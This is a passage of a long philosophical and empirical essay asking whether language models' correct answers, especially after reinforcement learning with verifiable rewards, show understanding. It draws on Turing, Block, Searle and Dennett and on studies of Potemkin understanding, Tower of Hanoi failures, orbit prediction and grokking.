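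Frank's comparison with chess understates how much formal rules leave open. The rules determine whether a step is valid, but not which of the many valid steps is worth taking. Early Go programs followed the rules perfectly but evaluated positions badly. AlphaGo learned to evaluate them well, and judgement is useful outside formal subjects too. Frank's point about experiments is harder to answer. R1-Zero needed millions of automatically checked attempts. A laboratory experiment can also check an answer, but it may take weeks, cost a lot and give a noisy result.

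Researchers are also building verifiers for new kinds of task. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that generate puzzles and check the solutions. Many puzzles, such as sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check. After filtering, 418 kinds of puzzle remained. Training on them raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 9.8% to 14.0%, although the training set included no competition mathematics. It also raised the model's score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, from 11.2% to 14.3%.

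*UI-Mate* (2026) extends the approach to operating a computer. Its verifiers inspect the computer's state after the model finishes. Each must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for an example of the finished task. A verifier could meet both conditions and still misjudge other outcomes, so a second stage tests whether it checks what the instruction asks for.

These projects extend RLVR well beyond mathematics, but only to tasks whose results a program can check. He and colleagues removed topics that did not suit rule-based checking. For an essay, a diagnosis or a business plan, developers would mostly have to rely on model judges, which have higher error rates, or wait for real-world results. The new verifiers show that checking can work outside mathematics, but not that other fields have anything as reliable as Lean.

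Laboratories rarely disclose what mix of training their models received, so it is an inference that RLVR made the models good at mathematics, though both sides of this dispute tend to assume it. Companies often combine RLVR with training on human preferences, and in the experiment by Yin and colleagues either one alone raised MATH-500 scores by about the same amount. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof could reflect the mathematical text it learned from, imitation of worked solutions, human preferences, RLVR, the use of Lean during the work and Alpöge's guidance. RLVR probably played a large part, since mathematics and programming suit it well. To measure that part, someone would have to train the same model without RLVR, which only the laboratories can do.

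## Philosophical arguments for and against inferring understanding from performance

Measuring how much RLVR adds to performance would not show whether better performance means better understanding. Since the first computers, philosophers have argued about whether understanding can be inferred from performance, often by imagining machines that behave perfectly and stipulating how they work inside. Some of these arguments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different senses of understanding.

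### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. (In later versions, the interrogator simply has to tell a machine from a person.)

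Turing defended this replacement against Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who held that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. His reasoning comes to this:

1. Nobody can feel another person's thinking, so we judge that other people think by what they say and do.
2. A machine that did as well as a person under open-ended questioning would give us the same grounds.
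3. So anyone who accepts these grounds for people should accept them for the machine.

How strongly a performance supports a claim of understanding depends on the questions asked. Turing compares the imitation game to an oral examination, which tests whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet's author whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the author says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the author answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. These questions test explanatory understanding because they ask why a word is there and what would follow from changing it. The verifier in RLVR checks one answer, with no follow-up questions,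 so a high success rate is weaker evidence of understanding than a good performance in Turing's examination.

Turing's test is meant to identify machines that think, but failing it does not rule out thinking. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play the imitation game badly. The most serious objection to the test is that a machine might also play the game well without thinking.

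### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block improved Turing's proposal before attacking it. Because interrogators can be gullible, he removed them and defined intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity.

A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might use those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on for the rest of the hour. Block says it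 has "the intelligence of a toaster", and argues:

1. A machine could reply sensibly to anything an interrogator typed just by looking up the replies.
2. Such a machine would have no intelligence.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

To support the second premise, Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to be a genius until we learn his method. Block adds that even if the machine's list had come into existence by cosmic accident, without any copying, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

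Block's machine would pass Turing's oral examination because its list includes good answers to the examiner's questions. But nothing in the machine represents how the parts of a subject depend on one another, so Block's argument is most relevant to model-based understanding. It also shows that giving correct explanations is not enough for explanatory understanding, because the machine could give them without working anything out.

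*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Block had considered that the machine's behaviour might differ from a person's because it fails once a conversation outlasts its list. He answered that people can't go on forever either, and that programmers could in principle make the list long enough for a human lifetime.

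### How big the table would be

Block gives a rough count. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10^15 of them make sense, a figure Block admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. Then there are

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

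The table could be much smaller, because the machine needs only one reply to each remark. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, which reduces the number of conversations to (10^15)^50 = 10^750. That is still far too many to store. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would run out of atoms at the interrogator's sixth remark, because five remarks allow 10^75 conversations and six allow 10^90.

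Block replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, even if no one could build it. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. We could reject a definition of "life" that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

This reply succeeds against the definition. But someone who infers understanding from a model's performance needs evidence rather than a definition. The size of the table matters here because it rules out one explanation of the performance. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 5 × 10^11 bits. Block estimates that there are 10^15 possible opening remarks, so the model could not store even a one-bit reply to each. If it can handle open-ended conversation, it must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations.

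A program too small to store every possible conversation might still not be doing anything very intelligent. Block suggests combining a smaller table with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1966 program that searched for key words such as "father" and returned stock replies. Beckmann and Queloz describe a common sceptical view that language models are real-world approximations of Block's machine, relying on word statistics and shallow rules of thumb. This version of the objection is much harder to dismiss, because the sheer number of possible conversations does not rule it out.

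The philosopher Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference, proposed changing the definition so that sensible replies count as intelligent only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion in searching. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on internal processing. He also noted that human brains may only postpone such an explosion, in which case a strict version of the condition would exclude people.

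### The Chinese room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that even a sophisticated program would not be enough for understanding. He started from a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never said so.

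Searle imagines doing the program's job himself, in Chinese, a language he can't read. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese symbols and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, and he identifies all of them purely by shape. With good enough rules, nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument is:

1. A person could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese.
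2. A computer running the program gains nothing from the program that this person lacks.
3. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

Searle says that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think. He rejects the idea that the right program is sufficient for thought on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies a broader target in functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role. According to *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, the example's main innovation was to have readers imagine carrying out the computation themselves instead of observing a system from outside.

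According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle also rejects the claim that a part of the man would then understand Chinese, because that part would have only the information that one squiggle follows another, not that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

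Defenders of the robot reply imagine the computer inside a robot with a camera and working arms, so that its symbols are causally connected to real things. Searle points out that they already concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of his Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he does not know this and is still only matching shapes.

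Searle's answer to the systems reply is open to challenge because it assumes that if the man doesn't understand something, no process he carries out can understand it either. A clerk could memorise AlphaZero's calculations and perform them without knowing that the numbers have anything to do with chess. He would choose superb moves, and the calculations would still contain the information about threats that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero's network. Because that information could still affect the moves, the clerk's ignorance doesn't show that the process lacks a model of chess.

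Searle could reply that the numbers are about chess only because people interpret them that way, as he says of the symbols in the Chinese room. This reply concerns semantic understanding, where the Chinese room argument is strongest. RLVR would not affect it, since better training would only improve the rules in the room. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (2022) treats the matter as less settled now that neural networks form their own internal representations.

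Even Searle accepts that we would find it irresistible to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved like a person across a wide range of situations, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks that learning a program produced the behaviour would remove our reason for doing so.

### Competence without comprehension

Dennett starts from the opposite end and considers how comprehension could arise at all. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people who did scientific calculations by hand, and many of them had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that the work could be done by something with no idea what arithmetic is. Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), compares this to natural selection, which produced the eagle's eye without any understanding of optics. He argues:

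1. Living things consist of parts, such as the proteins that move materials around a cell, that are not themselves alive and comprehend nothing.
2. Such parts are enough for all the other competences that life requires.
3. We have no good reason to think that comprehension is the one exception.
4. So comprehension can also arise from parts that lack it, and it can do so by degrees.

Brains understand things even though single neurons don't, which is an answer to people who think a machine can't understand anything because none of its components do. It doesn't directly refute Searle, who agrees about brains and neurons but denies that a program could supply whatever it is about the brain that produces understanding.

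Dennett's argument also does not show how much comprehension a system has when it succeeds at a particular task. His example is the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more food. This benefit explains why natural selection preserved the behaviour, but the chick does not need to understand this reason or have it represented anywhere in its brain. However, Dennett thinks that the more competent a system becomes, the less plausible it is to say that it has no comprehension at all. His account fits model-based understanding best, since a model can cover more or less of a subject.

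Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, similarly argue against treating cognition as all-or-nothing. In one of their examples, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Language models could often work out that the person would expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would expect chocolate. Ullman concluded that such models probably have no "theory of mind", the ability to track what others believe. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the question spelled out what a transparent bag lets someone see. Those errors apparently came from failing to infer that the person could see the popcorn, rather than from being unable to represent beliefs.

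Failing one task doesn't prove that a system entirely lacks an ability and, by the same reasoning, passing doesn't prove that it has the ability fully. Keller and Eisenmann support their view partly with evidence that cognitive abilities vary among people, but this doesn't establish that every machine has them to some extent. Searle already grants that understanding has degrees. He understands English well, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all, but he puts computers at zero.

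Keller and Eisenmann also cite a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that distinguishes accounts of understanding based on ability from those based on internal models. A machine can qualify under the first kind by behaving well and passing benchmarks, yet fail under the second. Block's table would be an extreme example of such a machine.

### Explanatory understanding and new cases

Alison Hills, who wrote *Understanding Why* (2016), holds that to understand something, people must be able to use an explanation of it, not just repeat it. Beckmann and Queloz cite her and Henk de Regt for the view that understanding lets people handle new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different.

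For example, the sum of the primes below 20 is 77, which is odd because the list contains 2 and seven odd primes. Seven odd numbers add up to an odd number, and adding 2 leaves it odd. Someone could memorise this explanation, but someone who understands it can also say, without adding up the list again, that including the next prime, 23, will make the total even (100) and that then including 29 will make it odd again (129). They can also say that the total would still be odd without the 2.

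An argument from performance to explanatory understanding can use this:

1. A person who grasps why something is so can work out what happens in cases where the same reason leads to a different result.
2. A system that has only memorised results and explanations will get many such cases wrong.
3. So success across many new cases of this kind is evidence of explanatory understanding, and success on familiar cases is much weaker evidence.

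In principle, Block's table defeats this argument too, because its programmers would have listed the answers to the new cases. The main practical difficulty is finding cases that are new to a model trained on a large share of what people have written. A model might also have learned a rule that tracks the right answer, such as that each further prime switches the total between odd and even, without grasping the reason for it. Asking the model why the pattern holds, and whether it would hold for a list without any odd numbers, would help show whether it grasps the reason.

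### What an outcome reward selects

The philosophers' machines come with their inner workings specified. A trained model's inner workings depend on what training favoured. Turing anticipated this problem. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, thought that a great many solutions would probably do so, and expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. Applied to RLVR, the argument is:

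1. If two ways of solving the training problems produce equally many correct answers, an outcome reward gives them equal marks.
2. Some ways of producing correct answers involve no understanding of the subject.
3. So training favours understanding only where it produces more correct answers than the alternatives, or where it is the easiest successful approach for the model to reach.

Which approach is easiest depends on the base model, because GRPO favours approaches that the model already uses. This can work in favour of understanding if those approaches include sound methods learned from human text.

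The reward contains very little information about how to solve a problem. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil can't receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments. R1-Zero's training included about 5.3 million attempts. If each received one right-or-wrong mark, the marks contained at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. That could help the model choose between methods, but it was hardly enough to specify them. Still, this limits understanding less than it might seem to. The results of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games also come to less than ten megabytes, and it learned to play from scratch because the rules and its own search supplied the rest of the information.

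Of the three senses of understanding, an outcome reward is most likely to favour the model-based one, because a good model of a subject often leads to better answers. It favours explanatory understanding only where grasping the reason helps to solve the problem. If semantic understanding requires consciousness, and consciousness makes no difference to the answers, the reward can't favour semantic understanding.

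A simple reward does not have to produce simple processing. Keller and Eisenmann reject the corresponding argument about next-token prediction. They note that evolution's basic objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, yet animals developed complicated goals such as defending territory and forming social bonds. The comparison is fair, but evolution also produced the cuckoo chick's routine. The objective is the same in both cases, so we can't infer the kind of process from it.

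### Whether varied tasks make shortcuts too costly

One objection is that shortcuts work only on narrow tasks. A model trained on many kinds of hard problems would need a new shortcut for each, while a general method would cover them all. The same reasoning rules out Block's lookup table, which would eventually need an absurd amount of memory.

A phenomenon called grokking provides some direct evidence for this. As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, a model at first seems only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list of cases with a compact rule. The model handles the training examples both before and after the change, so a high training score alone would not reveal it.

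How far variety helps depends on what the shortcut and the general method each achieve. Suppose that a shortcut always works on familiar problems and always fails on unusual ones. A sound method works on both kinds, but it takes more steps, and slips make it fail one time in ten. The success rates are then:

| Approach | 5% of problems unusual | 30% of problems unusual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut only | 95% | 70% |
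| Sound method only | 90% | 90% |
| Shortcut on familiar problems, sound method on unusual ones | 99.5% | 97% |

When few training problems are unusual, the shortcut earns more reward than the sound method. As the objection predicts, this order reverses when more of them are unusual. But if the model can tell the two kinds of problem apart, it earns the most reward in both cases by using the shortcut on ordinary problems and the sound method on unusual ones. Varied problems therefore reward the sound method without removing the reward for the shortcut. This fits the mix of shallow and deep mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz report in language models. A model with such a mix would wrongly apply the shortcut to an unusual problem that looked familiar.

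The number of training tasks is also a poor measure of their variety. KataGo played millions of games against itself and still misjudged ring-shaped groups, which seldom arose in those games. A set of ten million algebra problems could likewise leave out the kind on which a shortcut fails.

GRPO also gets no training signal from problems that the model always solves, so it does not push the model to replace a shortcut that always works on them with a method that also works elsewhere. In grokking, by contrast, the network keeps changing long after it has memorised its examples. The objection from variety is therefore weaker for problems the model always solves than for those it sometimes gets wrong, where a better method can increase the reward.

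## Tests meant to tell understanding from correct answers

A model that relies on a shortcut can answer every problem correctly if the test leaves out the cases where the shortcut fails, so researchers have built tests around those cases. Some ask a model to use a concept it has just defined. Others enlarge or alter a familiar problem, or examine what a network has learned internally and how it applies this to a new task.

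People test each other informally in similar ways. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that we can quickly judge how competent someone is by asking for the principle behind something, posing a what-if question or setting one hard case. A few questions are enough because these abilities usually go together in people, though they may not in a language model.

### Exams written for people

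*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) develops this worry into an argument about exams. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables rather than seven will say so when asked for a definition, and will write every haiku one syllable too long. Because human misunderstandings tend to be systematic in this way, an examiner needs only a few well-chosen questions to rule them out. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone.

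In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct one. A set of questions is a keystone if f\* is the only interpretation a person might hold that gets all of them right. The argument is:

1. An exam covers only a tiny part of what someone who understands a concept can do.
2. A pass is still good evidence about people, because no human misunderstanding would get every keystone question right.
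3. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, pass the exam and fail elsewhere.
4. So an exam designed for people is a valid test of a machine only if the machine errs as people do.

The last step is slightly too strong. An exam would also work for a machine with strange misunderstandings if the questions happened to expose them. But nobody designed the questions to do that, so we would need evidence that they do.

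To look for such failures, the team chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models were asked to define each concept, classify examples, write examples that met certain conditions and edit others, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed at the other tasks after a correct definition. It also shows how often a model rejected its own example of a concept, or accepted its own counterexample, when asked about it in a separate conversation.

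| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Inconsistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

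The classification and inconsistency figures are doubled so that guessing would score 1. The average of 0.55 for classification means the models got about 28% of the examples wrong. They failed 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly identified the word as not rhyming. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which GPT-4o gave a correct method for comparing decimals but answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

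These results are good evidence that a correct definition from a model says little about whether it can use the concept, but weaker evidence that models err in ways people don't. People can also recite a definition without being able to apply it, so a definition alone is a doubtful test of understanding. When Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct classifications, later answers became only modestly easier to predict. They argued from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they reported no scores from people on the same tasks, so it is hard to tell how unusual a 40% failure rate is. Careful readers might also disagree on some tasks, such as spotting a psychological bias in a Reddit post.

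A second procedure needs no human marking. A model that has answered a question correctly writes related questions, answers them and grades its answers. About 31% of the time, the answer or the grade was wrong. One Claude model asked itself how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it. The mismatch shows that there was an error, but only a person who works out the family tree can tell whether it was in the answer or the grade.

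All seven models in the table date from 2024 or January 2025, so the rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. Newer models might do much better on these 32 concepts, but the argument about exams would still apply to them.

### Puzzles that grow

Another approach is to keep a problem's rules and change its size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without a larger disk resting on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but leaves the method unchanged. Someone who knows the general method can therefore solve six disks, but having memorised the solution for five is not enough.

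In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Software checked every move. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Close to this point they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

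Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models lack generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. A steep fall does not establish this, however. Suppose that a model knows the method and makes each move correctly with a fixed probability:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
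| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine. If its errors were independent, 18.2% implies that it got 99.3% of moves right. At the same accuracy, it would solve about 3% of attempts with nine disks, or on average less than one of the 25 attempts the team made at each size. R1's apparent collapse between eight and nine disks is therefore about what a constant error rate would produce. If the models already knew the method and slipped while carrying it out, that would also explain why supplying it didn't help.

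A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of a ten-disk puzzle but made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks. It completed the 31 moves of a five-disk tower almost perfectly, yet failed an 11-move version of River Crossing, in which three pairs of actors and agents share a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. Because the River Crossing solution is short, failing to find it is better evidence of dependence on familiar examples than failing on tall towers is.

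### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to Shojaee and colleagues largely written by the model Claude Opus, raises three main objections. Each move in a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens to list, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out of space at about 12 or 13 disks. Some models wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked the models wrong for not finding one.

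The River Crossing objection was right, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out the impossible puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. The main result still holds, because the models failed well below the sizes that were removed. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early to be explained by a shortage of space. Lawsen concedes that the failures began earlier than expected from the limits and suggests that the models stopped before reaching them, which could explain an incomplete list but not an illegal move.

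Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of asking for all 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. They compare this to letting a student use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands.

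Both versions of the test are poor evidence about understanding. The long list mostly tests whether a model can carry out a simple routine hundreds of times without a slip, which people also find hard. The program may only test whether it can recall a textbook example. Changing a rule would be more informative. If disks may no longer move directly between the two outer pegs, the usual program fails, and the shortest solution for three disks takes 26 moves instead of seven. Someone who understands why the usual method works can adapt it: move the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk to the middle peg, bring the smaller ones back and continue. (Puzzle books also cover this variant, so a real test would need a less familiar one.)

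Keller and Eisenmann describe such tests for reasoning about beliefs. GPT-4 passed a well-known test that asks what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed when the story was reworded. Failing after such a small change suggests that the earlier pass depended on the familiar version, though the rewording may have added a new difficulty, as the transparent popcorn bag did.

### Later models on long tasks

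Newer models can carry out much longer routines. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps fail independently, GPT-5's accuracy was about 99.99% per step and Gemini's about 99.8%. This small difference in reliability would be enough to make the task 18 times as long, so the gap in length probably doesn't reflect a similar gap in how well the models understand addition.

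*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went much further by dividing the Tower of Hanoi into single moves. Its system completed a 20-disk tower, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. This shows that the failure on long towers is largely a reliability problem that good engineering can overcome. People designed the way the system divides the task, so the result is not evidence that the language model planned the solution.

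More recent models still show sharp falls in accuracy. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy often dropped by more than half beyond a certain difficulty and that longer reasoning did not reliably help. They take an abrupt drop as a sign of rules of thumb because they assume that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. But their own formula gives the chance of success as the accuracy per step raised to the number of steps. Under that formula, a sound method with occasional slips also produces an abrupt drop when each increase in puzzle size doubles the number of steps.

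Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in May 2026. Success at the olympiad and failure at tall Tower of Hanoi puzzles are less contradictory than they look, because an olympiad problem needs a good idea and a fairly short proof, while a tall tower needs thousands of moves but no new idea.

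### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make correct predictions without having learned the theory that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this by giving a trained network a little data on a new but related quantity and examining how it predicts the rest. A physicist with a few measured forces would use the law of gravity to work out the others. If a network has learned that law, its predictions should follow it.

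They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. In new systems it predicted the next position with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of simply assuming that the planet had stayed where it was. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions of other forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law behind its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. When a simple prediction method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

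The comparison gives the simple method an advantage. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but in the simulations that mass had no noticeable effect on the orbit, so the network could not have inferred it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training. Since the masses are constant within a system, this should leave only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's paths, and the formula was wrong again.

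Vafa and colleagues compare the network to Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits before Isaac Newton explained them. This comparison is more generous than it may seem, because Kepler's ellipses describe how a planet's positions depend on one another, and on Dellsén's account grasping this would already be some understanding of the solar system. The network lacks a model that connects the positions to forces, and so to problems other than predicting orbits.

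Tests on the board game Othello gave more mixed results. Networks trained on records of games chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When they had to generalise from a few examples, however, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Their training had only required them to predict the next move, which they could do largely without distinguishing such boards. Yet they had learned something useful about the board, because the same training helped with new questions about it. A transformer trained on games scored 95.6% when asked whether black or white had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

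A small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. Each model received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that they were forces, and had to predict the rest. These models have certainly read Newton's law, so they may have failed only because they did not recognise where to apply it. Recognising where a law applies is part of understanding it, but a person given the same unlabelled numbers might miss it too.

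### From memorised sums to a general method

Beckmann and Queloz draw a more favourable conclusion from research on the internal workings of networks. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal evidence:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures.
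- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a collection of separate facts with a compact mechanism that produces them.

The top tier is the closest to model-based understanding, and its best worked-out example is a small network that learned to add. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), cited by Beckmann and Queloz, trained the network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The training data held 30% of the possible sums, which the network at first memorised while failing on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other 70% rose sharply, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues also worked out what the network was computing.

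The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. To add 9 and 7:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210.
2. Combine the two rotations. Together they make 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120. The network does this by multiplying sines and cosines, using the rule cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from 120 degrees. The answer 4 lies exactly at 120 degrees and scores 1, while its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87.
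4. Repeat with a dial on which each hour turns the hand five times as far, and add the scores. Now 4 has a total of 2 and no other answer has more than 1, so it stands out clearly.

The network used five such dials for its 113 numbers. When the researchers removed any of the five, its answers got much worse, while removing other components did little harm or even helped. This shows that the network relied on the mechanism. The researchers also found that the mechanism formed gradually, well before the score on new sums rose. For a long time, then, the network's perfect score on the practice sums and poor score on the others gave no sign of what it was learning.

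The case proves that training can move a network from memorising answers to using a general method. It does not show how often this happens in large language models, where many tasks compete for the same weights. This network had one narrow task, and its designers could list every possible question. The network also lacks explanatory understanding, since it can't say why the method works or adapt the method if the rule changes.

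These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues. The adding network's general method gave correct answers to all the sums, including those it had not practised. The orbit network could predict positions very accurately without a law of force, so nothing in its training favoured learning one.

### Why no single test settles the matter

Passing a test is convincing evidence of understanding only if the system has not trained for it. Puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi are especially easy to train for, because the software that checks the moves can serve as the verifier in RLVR. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), small transformers trained directly on a planning puzzle solved every test problem across a wide range of sizes after as few as 30 training examples. Such a high score could come from a general method or from one that works only on that puzzle. KataGo's developer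 ran into the same problem when the program learned to defend against one ring attack but lost to the next.

Internal tests are harder to train for, but their results are easy to overinterpret. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so researchers also need interventions like those of Jenner and colleagues on Leela. When Anthropic's researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge pattern to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect what Claude writes, but that level is far outside normal operation. Smaller changes would be better evidence of what the pattern does in an ordinary conversation.

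Failures also have several possible causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, its use on a particular occasion. For example, a child who can reason about beliefs may fail a test of that ability because the question confused her. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reasonably proposes that a failure is good evidence of a missing ability only if no other explanation is equally good. Such an explanation is obvious for a slip on move 300 of Tower of Hanoi but harder to find for an error on move 4 of River Crossing.

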